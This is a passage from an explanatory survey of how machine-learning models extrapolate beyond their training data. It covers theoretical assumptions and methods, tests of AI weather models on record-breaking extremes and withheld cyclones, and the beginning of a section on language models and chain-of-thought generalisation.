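Shen and Meinshausen measure the strength of an assumption by how far apart two functions that satisfy it can be at a distance δ outside the training range, if they agree everywhere inside it. This maximum gap is zero for linear functions and 2Lδ for functions whose slope is never steeper than L. If the functions are only known to be increasing, the gap has no limit.

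In the fuel example from the previous section, the multiplier is 1.5 at −30 °C, the coldest temperature measured. If it never changes by more than 0.01 per degree, it must be between 1.2 and 1.8 at −60 °C. An engineer who knew only that colder engines need more fuel could conclude that the multiplier at −60 °C is at least 1.5, but couldn't set an upper limit.

### Linear targets

Ordinary linear regression can learn a linear function of d variables from d suitable examples. A ReLU network needs more because its slope can change between regions of the input. With one input, it can have one slope for positive values and another for negative values, so examples with positive inputs don't determine the slope for negative ones.

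Xu and colleagues prove that 2d examples are enough for a two-layer ReLU network to match a linear function of d variables everywhere, under the same idealised conditions as in their theorem about straight-line extrapolation. The examples must be d perpendicular inputs and their opposites, such as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for two variables. Their Theorem 2 covers examples drawn at random. If the support of the training distribution contains a connected region that reaches out from the origin in every direction, such as a cube around the origin, the network's predictions converge to the linear function, inside and outside the support, as the number of examples grows.

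Experiments with ordinary networks agreed with the theorem. Errors outside the training range were small when the data covered all directions, and much larger when one variable was constant or some variables had only one sign.

Whether data cover all directions depends on where zero is. Temperatures in kelvin are all positive, so they cover only one side of it, but the common practice of subtracting each variable's average usually puts the origin among the data. Gaps caused by correlated variables are harder to fix. Xu and colleagues give the example of a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts. In the engine recordings, throttle opening and air are also correlated, so the direction that combines a wide-open throttle with little air is missing.

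### Building in the non-linear step

Few useful functions are linear, but many consist of linear steps and one non-linear step that the designer knows. Xu and colleagues studied such functions using graph neural networks. These networks take as input a graph, which is a set of nodes, such as towns, connected by edges, such as roads. In each round, a small network calculates a value from each of a node's neighbours, and the model combines these values, usually by adding them.

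The shortest distance from a starting town to town u follows a simple rule:

distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

Suppose u has two neighbours, 3 km and 5 km from the start, and the roads from them to u are 4 km and 1 km long. The shortest distance from the start to u is the smaller of 3 + 4 = 7 km and 5 + 1 = 6 km. If the designer makes each node take the minimum, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear, so it can also handle roads much longer than those in training. If each node adds its neighbours' values instead, the small network has to approximate the minimum, and the approximation is likely to fail outside the training range.

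In tests, networks that took the minimum extrapolated well to graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths, but networks that added did not. The choice made much less difference on graphs similar to the training graphs. Errors were also larger when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

A simpler task is to find the largest number of edges at any node in a graph. Xu and colleagues proved that a network that takes a maximum at the end learns the right function for this task if the training graphs are varied enough. Training only on rings fails, for example, because every node in a ring has exactly two edges.

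The designer can also put the non-linear step into the inputs. To predict how objects move under gravity, a network needs the sum, over all other objects v, of

mass of v × (position of v − position of u) / distance³

A network that received the masses and positions of gravitating objects separately did poorly on unfamiliar masses and distances. When Xu and colleagues calculated the fraction in the law of gravity for each pair of objects in advance, the network only had to add the results, and it extrapolated better. The fraction gave the network no new information, but calculating it requires knowing that law. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of success takes knowledge of the subject or an extensive search over models.

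### Turning extrapolation into interpolation

For a periodic function, the right inputs can remove the need to extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on sin(x) between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. They then trained the same network with sin(x) and cos(x) as its inputs instead of x. These inputs are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and the training range covers the whole circle. For instance, x = 2π gives the same point as x = 0.

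Both versions had an error of 0.3% in the training range. Outside it, they were very different, as were two pretrained models, TabPFN for tables of data and TimesFM for forecasting:

| Model | Error without periodic inputs | Error with periodic inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

If the true function had been the Taylor polynomial, the network with periodic inputs would have been wrong by 99.8%.

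This test is easy because one of the new inputs is already the answer. A harder test uses Kepler's third law, under which a planet's orbital period is proportional to a^1.5 / M^0.5, where a is the planet's distance from its star and M is the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets closer to their stars than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested them on 481 more distant ones. A network given a and M directly had an error of 79.0%. A linear regression on their logarithms had an error of 3.8% and estimated the exponents as 1.493 and −0.493. The regression's success may be partly circular, because astronomers often use the same law to calculate a planet's distance from its period.

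The network's error was still 60.9% when it received the logarithms. The law is a straight line in logarithms, but the network didn't continue it as a straight line beyond the training data. Correct extrapolation therefore depends on the model as well as the inputs.

Converting only some of a model's periodic inputs to sines and cosines can make it extrapolate worse than converting none. In a test with four periodic variables, Aguilar and colleagues found an error outside the training range of between 0.50 and 0.60 when they converted only some of the variables, compared with 0.35 when they converted none. In a related test, converting every variable gave an error of 0.008 with the correct frequency and 0.258 with a frequency 10% too low. But inside the training range, the wrong frequency had the smaller error, so a designer who compared the two there would have chosen the wrong one.

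Correcting inputs with a physical model can also help with images. Hospitals stain tissue samples differently, and a network trained to find tumours in images from three hospitals did much worse on images from another. The chance that it scored a random tumour image higher than a random normal one fell from 99.8% to 75.4%. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised this to 98.4%. Standardising each image's colours instead raised it to 98.7%, so the physical model wasn't essential.

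### Predicting from differences

With periodic inputs, the designer must know the period. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, describe a method that can discover this kind of structure. It predicts the output for a new input x from a training example x′, called an anchor, and the difference Δ = x − x′:

prediction = f(Δ) · g(x′)

Here f and g are networks that each output a list of numbers, and the dot means to multiply the lists term by term and add the results. If the training inputs run from 20 to 40, the method can treat x = 50 as the anchor 35 plus a difference of 15. The training data includes both the anchor and the difference, since 20 and 35 are also 15 apart, but the combination is new.

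This works for a sine wave because

sin(x′ + Δ) = cos Δ × sin x′ + sin Δ × cos x′

so lists of two numbers are enough, and the training data show the networks every value of Δ and x′ that they need. Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the error under three assumptions: the target has this form, the training pairs cover enough combinations, and no term in the lists is redundant. The bound is loose. Even in the best case for a sine wave, it allows the squared error outside the range to be about 2,300 times the error inside.

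In practice, the method extrapolated periodic functions accurately but did much worse on polynomials. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of periodic functions. That can't be the whole explanation, because polynomials also have the required form. A quadratic, for example, needs lists of only three numbers. Some of the terms may be too small in the training range for the networks to learn accurately.

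The method also has a limited reach. Training inputs from 20 to 40 differ by at most 20, so the method can't extrapolate below 0 or above 60. In the researchers' tests, predictions were accurate up to about one training-range width beyond each end of the range.

This method gave mostly good results in tests on simulated robots. When a robot had to push an object to targets on the opposite side from those in training, it missed by 0.02 on average with this method and by 0.26 with an ordinary network. A linear model did just as well as this method when the robot only had to reach a target.

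### Smooth functions

A smoothness assumption can also guarantee accurate extrapolation, but only up to a certain distance. Adcock and colleagues study holomorphic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point, even for complex inputs. Many equations in physics and engineering have solutions that are holomorphic functions of the equations' parameters.

Extrapolating even a very smooth function can be unstable. A polynomial of degree 10 can stay between −1 and 1 for all x between −1 and 1, yet reach about 7,564 at x = 1.5. If measurement errors add one thousandth of this polynomial to training data from that interval, no value changes by more than 0.001, but the prediction at x = 1.5 could be off by about 7.6.

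Adcock and colleagues describe the smoothness of a function by a number bᵢ for each variable, which is smaller the more smoothly the function depends on that variable, and a total budget ε. Training inputs lie between −1 and 1 in every variable, and test inputs between −ω and ω. One version of their result guarantees that the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples, if the bᵢ shrink fast enough and

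(ω + √(ω² − 1))³ − 1 < ε / Σ bᵢ

The left side is 2.8 for a range 10% wider than the training range, 17 for a range 50% wider and 51 for a range twice as wide. So each wider range requires a much smoother function.

As long as the sum of the bᵢ stays the same, adding variables doesn't make the condition on ω stricter, whereas the usual bounds based on the distance between distributions get worse with every added variable. With few variables, avoiding instability outside the training range makes the error fall much more slowly than it does inside, but with many variables the guaranteed rate can be the same in both.

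In experiments on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on simulated fluid flow, errors outside the training range kept falling as the number of examples grew, though more slowly than errors inside it. The theorems cover only polynomials and special tanh networks that approximate them, so they give no guarantee for an ordinary network trained in the usual way.

### Information in the noise

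Noise usually makes learning harder, but it sometimes provides information about inputs outside the training range. Suppose the coldest recorded coolant temperature is −20 °C, but the engine block can be up to 5 °C warmer or colder than the recorded value, and the right injection time depends on the block's temperature. Some of the examples recorded at −20 °C then come from engines with blocks at −25 °C, and their injection times are right for that colder temperature.

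Shen and Meinshausen describe this situation as

Y = g(X + η)

where η is random noise that affects the input before the function g does. In the more common model, Y = g(X) + η, the noise only blurs the output, so the data contain no information about g beyond the recorded range.

To use the extra information, a model must learn the whole distribution of outputs for each input, because the average alone doesn't show which injection times belong to the coldest engines. Their method, engression, trains a network g(X, e) that takes a random number e as an extra input. It minimises

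E|Y − g(X, e)| − ½ E|g(X, e) − g(X, e′)|

where E means the average and e′ is a second random number. The first term pulls the network's outputs towards the real ones. The second keeps them spread out, so that they match the real variation instead of all moving to the middle.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that if g is smooth and always increases or always decreases, and the noise can be arbitrarily large, then the distribution of outputs inside the training range determines the distribution everywhere. Under the same assumptions about g, the common model places no constraint on the distribution outside that range. With real data, correct extrapolation is possible only for a limited distance beyond the training range. In the coolant example, the noise makes it possible to infer what happens at −25 °C but not at −60 °C.

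In a test on air-quality data, engression and ordinary networks learned to predict one pollutant from another after training on only the lowest quarter of the input values. Beyond that range, the ordinary networks' predictions scattered widely, while engression's stayed accurate for some distance before starting to drift.

The assumption about noise is partly testable from the data. If noise affects the input before g is applied, outputs should vary more where g is steep. But the same pattern could arise if noise affects the output and is larger there, and the data would then give engression no information about g outside the training range.

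### A range instead of a single prediction

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, calculate lower and upper limits for the true function outside the training range. They assume that a chosen derivative of the function is never more extreme outside that range than inside it.

Suppose the fuel multiplier rises by 0.002 to 0.008 for each degree of cooling in the measured range, and rises fastest at −30 °C. If the slope stays within those limits, the multiplier at −60 °C is between 1.56 and 1.74. The engine in the example needed 1.8, which is outside this range because the curve keeps getting steeper below −30 °C.

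The designer can instead assume that the second derivative stays within its observed range, so the slope changes by between 0 and 0.00015 per degree outside the data too. The lower limit at −60 °C is then the straight-line value of 1.74, and the upper limit is 0.00015 × 30² / 2 higher, or 1.81. This range is narrower and contains the right answer, but nothing in the data showed which derivative to use.

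An engineer can add these limits to any existing model. Where data are plentiful, the two limits coincide and the prediction stays the same. They move apart as data become scarce, so the gap between them also indicates how much a prediction relies on extrapolation.

### Robots just outside their design range

Most experiments compare inputs inside the training range with inputs well outside it. In *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*, Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) increased the distance in steps. They trained four kinds of network on 80,000 simulated designs of a flexible robot arm to predict the arm's shape when tendons inside it pull. The inputs included the arm's length, thickness and stiffness, and the tension in each tendon. They then tested the networks on designs that exceeded the top of every training range by 0–5%, 5–10%,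 10–15% or 15–20%.

Accuracy improved in the first step outside the training ranges, in some cases from about 90% to 97%. The researchers explain that thicker arms made of stiffer material bend less, so their shapes are easier to predict. An arm's resistance to bending grows with the fourth power of its thickness, so a design at the top of the ranges for thickness and material stiffness is more than seven times as stiff as one in the middle.

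Beyond that, errors grew, and quickly for most of the networks. The network that predicts the position and rotation of the arm's backbone was the most accurate inside the training range but became the least accurate outside it. The errors of a closely related network, which predicts the positions of the tendons directly, levelled off, making it the best of the four at the largest distances. Frieden and colleagues suspect that the calculation that produces a valid rotation magnifies small errors.

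### Who supplies the extrapolation?

In the Kepler's law example, the designer largely does the extrapolating by choosing the assumption it depends on, and the model only fills in details. Taking logarithms and fitting a straight line amounts to writing the formula "period = constant × a^p × M^q" and using data to find the constant, p and q. Engineers do much the same when they choose linear extension for a look-up table and measure the entries on a test engine.

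Other methods learn more from the data. Netanyahu and colleagues did not specify in their method that a function was periodic, and engression learns the shape of g from the data. These methods' assumptions also apply to many problems, whereas a substitute value of 80 °C is useful only for coolant.

A model's assumption about how a curve continues can even come from other data. TimesFM had learned from many earlier time series, and it continued the sine wave fairly well without periodic inputs. But when the data came from the Taylor polynomial, it again predicted something close to a sine wave, with an error of 99.8%. A few points from the new curve weren't enough to change the assumption it had learned in earlier training.

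An engineer who writes a rule usually knows what it assumes, and a colleague can read the rule. A learned model's assumptions about inputs outside its training range may follow from a choice someone made for other reasons, such as using ReLU units because they train quickly. Good results inside the training range don't show whether those assumptions are correct.

Measurements slightly outside the range are much more informative. At x = 4, the sine and the Taylor polynomial differ by 0.095. With the same noise as before, 12 measurements there distinguish them as reliably as 51,000 between −π and π. Aguilar and colleagues therefore suggest holding back the outermost examples, training each candidate model on the rest, and choosing the model that best predicts the held-back examples. In 300 trials with data from a sine wave, this method always selected a model with periodic inputs. Ordinary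 cross-validation, which holds back examples at random, did so 81% of the time and otherwise chose a polynomial.

Such a test is reliable only if the differences it reveals continue further beyond the range. In the robot study, a test 5% beyond the range would have suggested that extrapolation was easier than interpolation. For the fuel controller, recordings at −35 °C would help an engineer choose a model for −40 °C, but would be much weaker evidence about −60 °C.

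## Can AI weather models forecast conditions never recorded before?

AI weather models can forecast temperatures that a place has never recorded, and the newest ones often do so better than the leading physics-based model. There is much less evidence that they can forecast an event with no equivalent anywhere in their training data, and one model failed to do so in the most direct experiment so far.

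Weather is a good test of extrapolation because each new record falls outside the range of past observations, and new records occur somewhere in the world every month. Researchers can also compare learned models with models built on physical equations, which apply in the same way whether or not conditions break a record.

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the temperatures, winds and pressures at points all over the globe and predicts their values a short time later, commonly six hours. It then uses its own prediction as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 six-hour steps. Developers usually train these models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A physics-based model instead calculates each step from the atmosphere's equations of motion, with approximations for processes too small for its grid,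 such as the rising air in storm clouds.

Learned models usually forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based ones. GraphCast, one of the best-known learned models, beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES, on 90% of 1,380 measures, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026). But *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that the best learned models still rely on physics-based ones for their training data and usually for the starting state of each forecast.

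### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, have low pressure at their centre, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues started with the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and removed every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This took out about a quarter of the data and almost all the storms in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the hurricane scale.

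They then trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little computing power to train, on the remaining data. For comparison, they also trained it on four other datasets: the full data, data with a random quarter removed but all strong storms kept, data missing strong storms only from the western Pacific, and data missing them only from the North Atlantic. They used five random seeds for each of the five training sets, producing 25 models.

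The test was to forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. The versions trained with strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The versions trained without them did much worse. When their forecasts began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened quickly at first, then much more slowly, and barely got below 980 hPa. When they began a day after, the predicted storm weakened.

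For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the team ran these five networks from 51 slightly different starting states. In all 255 forecasts, the storm weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and would have seen no sign of the error.

The usual tests would not have revealed this problem. The versions trained without strong storms forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the others did. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare.

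Models trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better. They forecast intensification for every test storm in that ocean, and many of the predicted storms had pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, their forecasts were about as good as those from models trained on the full data.

But the models needed examples of the same kind of storm. All the training sets included pressures below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics, but those examples didn't help the models forecast tropical storms. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts instead of the heat released by condensing water, and they have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

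Adding more physics to the model might not have helped either. In a real cyclone, the winds and pressure differences nearly satisfy a known balance equation. Close to the storm's centre, the versions trained on all the data violated this balance about as badly as the versions trained without strong storms, but predicted the intensification far better.

Sun and colleagues expect similar failures in other AI weather models, because those models learn in much the same way. But they tested only one model and one type of extreme weather, and some other types may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

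### Counting broken records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing models on records set in 2020. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into about 244,000 grid cells. They counted a temperature as a heat record if it exceeded the highest ERA5 value for the same cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. A mild January day could therefore count as a heat record even if every July was hotter.

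By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, and again 12 hours later, so there were fewer separate events than records.

Across all the weather of 2020, the AI models GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than the physics-based model HRES at most lead times, and they and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The AI forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. They also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the weather of 2018 and concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft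 cap near the most extreme local value in their training data.

These models give a single value for each place and time, whereas newer models give many possible values. In June 2026, two of the researchers, Zhang and Sebastian Engelke, suspected that the newer models would have similar limits (Dumé, 2026, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*).

### Why a correct average understates extremes

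Two papers from October 2026 dispute the idea of a cap: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026). Both argue that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which understates extremes even when it is correct.

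Suppose a town's record high is 41 °C, and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 40 °C, which is below the record even though there is a 40% chance of breaking it.

On the days like this when the record fell, the temperature was 42 or 44 °C, so the forecast was 3 °C too low on average. On the days that broke the record by at least 2 °C, the temperature was 44 °C and the forecast was 4 °C too low. The error grows with the margin over the record, as in Zhang's results, even though this forecast is the correct average and has no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever a correct average forecast is compared only with outcomes above some threshold.

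Scoring forecasts only on events chosen by their outcome also rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicted 43 °C on all these days would be off by only 1 °C on each record-breaking day, but 3 °C too warm on average across all the days.

Zhang and colleagues ran a check that avoids this problem. They selected the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. This left far fewer cases, but HRES still had smaller errors.

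Averaging alone also can't explain why HRES did better on the records. Suppose a single run of a physics-based model picked one of the five temperatures at random. It would predict records as often as they occur, so averaging could explain why the AI models predicted fewer. But on days when the record was broken, the random picks would still average 40 °C, and their typical (root-mean-square) error would be 4.2 °C, compared with 3.2 °C for a constant forecast of 40 °C. HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on such days, so it must have had some other advantage.

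### Two versions of the truth

One such advantage may come from the data used for scoring. Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. The ERA5 reconstruction comes from an older version of ECMWF's model with a grid spacing of about 31 km. The HRES analysis, the starting state of each HRES forecast, comes from newer versions with a spacing of about 9 km. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis.

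Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. These are the typical errors two days ahead, for the same set of ERA5 records:

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
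| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| Fuxi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

HRES looks much better than GraphCast on heat records when each model is scored against its own dataset, with an error of 0.87 °C against 1.42 °C. Every AI model beats HRES when all are scored against ERA5, but HRES beats all of them when the HRES analysis is the standard. The same reversal occurs for cold records and for temperatures on ordinary days, so much of the difference is unrelated to extremes.

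Zhang and colleagues had also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis, and HRES scored better, as this table would suggest. Their check that selects events by forecast doesn't settle which model is more accurate either, because the ranking can still depend on the reference data. For heat records that GraphCast and HRES both predicted, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 °C compared with 1.31 °C) but the larger error against the HRES analysis (1.09 °C compared with 0.90 °C).

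For temperature, the claim that HRES forecasts records better than these three models holds only with some choices of data. The claim holds up better for wind, since HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records with either dataset. But for wind records that both kinds of model had predicted, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the AI models did better when evaluated against ERA5.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

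A forecast that is too low can still be a useful warning. If one in five forecasts of 38 °C for a town has been followed by 42 °C, a forecaster can treat a forecast of 38 °C as a 20% chance of 42 °C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted the single forecasts for 2020 into probabilities in this way. Measured against ERA5, GraphCast's forecasts then contained more information about records than HRES's for every variable, type of record and lead time tested.

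This measures potential skill, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year they tested it on. A conversion fitted to earlier years can assign probability only to values that occurred in those years, so it gives a new record zero probability, much as a decision tree can't predict a value higher than any in its training data.

In a follow-up with Zhang on records from 2022, the team started all the models from the same data and scored them against the same data. HRES did better than the AI models on the records that occurred. After the team converted the forecasts to probabilities, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

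Weather services usually express uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts, called members, that start from slightly different estimates of the current weather. If 15 of 50 members predict a record, the forecast probability of a record is 30%. Recent AI models can also produce ensembles, so researchers can compare them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble without reducing either ensemble to a single number.

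Wessel and colleagues compared heat records set over land in 2022 with ensemble forecasts made up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI model from Google. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any physics-based member had predicted just 12 hours earlier.

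Much of the physics-based ensemble's problem was easy to correct. Wessel and colleagues adjusted its average and spread using its errors in earlier years, as many weather services do, and the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast fell to 9–16%. The AI models still had better Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record is broken, 0 if not), so it penalises both misses and false alarms. For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the original physics-based ensemble's, and the adjusted ensemble's was 14% better.

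Those figures compare the forecasts with the HRES analysis. Against ERA5, WeatherNext 2 did better than the physics-based ensemble on some measures and worse on others. Wessel and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again had the better Brier score, by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also studied 2022, comparing four AI ensembles with the physics-based one for cold and wind as well as heat. They scored only the part of each forecast beyond the record, but did so for every day, including days when no record fell. Measured against ERA5 at a lead time of two days, the AI models scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble for heat and 34–41% better for cold. For wind, three scored 16–19% better and the fourth, a small version of a larger model, scored 29%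 worse.

They then raised the threshold beyond the old record, measuring the increase in standard deviations of the local monthly extreme from year to year. If a town's July record is 38 °C and its hottest July temperature has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, a threshold two standard deviations beyond the record is 41 °C. At two standard deviations, the advantage for heat grew to 55–62% in forecasts two days ahead. For wind, WeatherNext 2 and one other model lost their advantage at longer lead times and were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble ten days ahead.

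Most of the large advantage for extreme heat came from days when nothing so extreme happened. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 readings in the year were that far beyond a heat record, and on those WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but it isn't the same as predicting unprecedented heat. The results for cold are stronger evidence that AI models can forecast unprecedented conditions, since all four did better than the physics-based ensemble on the 203 extreme readings themselves.

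Van Velthoven and colleagues add that part of the AI models' growing advantage for heat may come from using ERA5 to define records, because the physics-based ensemble's typical temperatures differ from ERA5's. When the HRES analysis was the standard instead, three of the four AI models were generally worse than the physics-based ensemble just beyond the heat record, though most of them still overtook it further out.

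A model can predict one feature of an extreme event well and another badly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. FGN predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, but the strongest winds it forecast were too weak. Its ERA5 training data also understates cyclone winds, so the model may have learned this error rather than failed to extrapolate.

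Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics-based models are better at forecasting record-breaking events, but their formal review excludes preprints, including the October replies. Those replies show that at least some AI models can forecast heat and cold beyond local records, but not that any model can forecast weather unlike anything in its training data.

### Local records and new kinds of weather

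A local record can be an ordinary event somewhere else. On 16 April 2024, a storm dropped up to 259.5 mm of rain on the United Arab Emirates in 24 hours, reportedly a national record. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport received about a year and a half's worth of rain. The rainfall was twice the region's highest in GraphCast's training data, yet GraphCast forecast it accurately eight days ahead.

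In a second paper, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this success to similar storms elsewhere in the world that were in GraphCast's training data. They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms. Only the Dubai storm's location was new to the model, as when a network trained on strong Atlantic cyclones has to forecast a strong Pacific one.

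Zhang's test and both October replies define records separately for each place and month, so they can't distinguish these two kinds of novelty. A temperature of 35 °C might be a record in northern Siberia and normal in Spain. A record is also an outcome, whereas the model's input is the state of the whole atmosphere several days earlier, which may not be unusual. Conversely, an unfamiliar weather pattern may break no records.

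Some of these "records" weren't new to the model at the place where they occurred. Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded everything from 1979 to 2017, but the WeatherNext 2 version that made the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. A place could have passed its old maximum in 2019, which would have given the model an example to learn from. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting records against 1979 to 2021. Zhang's test has the same problem, because the GraphCast version that made the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, but GraphCast did worse than HRES there despite this possible help.

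The October replies do not undermine the experiment that left strong cyclones out of the training data. All the FourCastNet versions used the same training method, and Sun and colleagues scored them on the same storms and data. Averaging and the choice of dataset affect every version, so neither can explain why only the versions trained without strong storms predicted a stall or a weakening. Wessel and colleagues themselves recommend this kind of experiment for finding out how much a forecast relies on similar events in training.

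Nobody has published the same experiment with a recent probabilistic model of the global atmosphere, but a study of rainfall comes close. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates possible storms from their initial rainfall. Its developers trained it without the 96 storm periods that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then used it to generate 32 versions of each missing storm, giving it only the initial rainfall and the information that the storm belonged to an extreme type. Many of the generated storms were more extreme than any in the training data.

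This suggests that a model that produces a range of outcomes can sometimes generate storms more extreme than any it was trained on. But forecasting such storms is harder than generating them, because a warning system also has to give them the right probability on the right day, whereas StormGen's developers had already specified that the storm would be extreme.

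## Do large language models work beyond their training data?

Large language models have solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so they can produce correct answers that were not in their training data. But in controlled experiments, small language models fail on slight variations of tasks they do perfectly in training. The difference seems to depend largely on whether familiar steps lead to the answer and whether anyone can check the answer before using it.

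A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. It writes an answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The training text usually runs to trillions of tokens, and the leading developers mostly don't disclose it. Outsiders therefore can't measure how far a question is from the training data, and a correct answer may be copied from that data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, cite this possible copying as one reason to distrust tests on ready-made models.

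Even a complete copy of the training text wouldn't settle whether a large language model works beyond its training data. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so almost every sum of two such numbers is new to any model. But each sum requires only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, which appear many times in the training text.

### Longer inputs, new combinations and new operations

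Suppose a model has learned to reverse short words and, separately, to replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Reversing a much longer word tests length generalisation. Reversing a word and then replacing its letters tests compositional generalisation, because only the combination is new. Sorting the letters would be a new operation if no training example involved sorting.

An operation missing from the training data is the closest equivalent of a coolant reading of −60 °C, since no training example shows what the output should be. However, a user can explain in the prompt what an operation such as sorting means, while a temperature reading comes with no explanation of how much fuel the engine needs.

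### An experiment with known training data

Zhao and colleagues made the training data themselves. Their models learned two operations on short strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem asked for two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the final one. Writing out steps like this is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

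| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Entire solution correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet twice | Alphabet twice | 100% |
| Alphabet twice, and one of each in both orders | Position twice | 0.01% |
| Alphabet twice | One of each | 0% |
| Alphabet twice | Position twice | 0% |

The last two results were practically inevitable because these models were trained only on the letter problems. A model trained without examples of the position operation had no information about what that operation does.

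The 0.01% result is more informative because the model had been trained on both operations. It always wrote the intermediate string correctly but almost always got the final one wrong. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models followed the most similar combination from training. For APPLE, that would mean writing the correct intermediate string, PPLEA, then applying the alphabet operation and answering CCYRN instead of PLEAP.

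When a model was trained on one of each operation in a single order and tested on the reverse order, its final answers were always right but its intermediate strings were always wrong. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so the model could apply the operations in the order used in training and still reach the correct answer. Grading only the final answers would have missed these errors.

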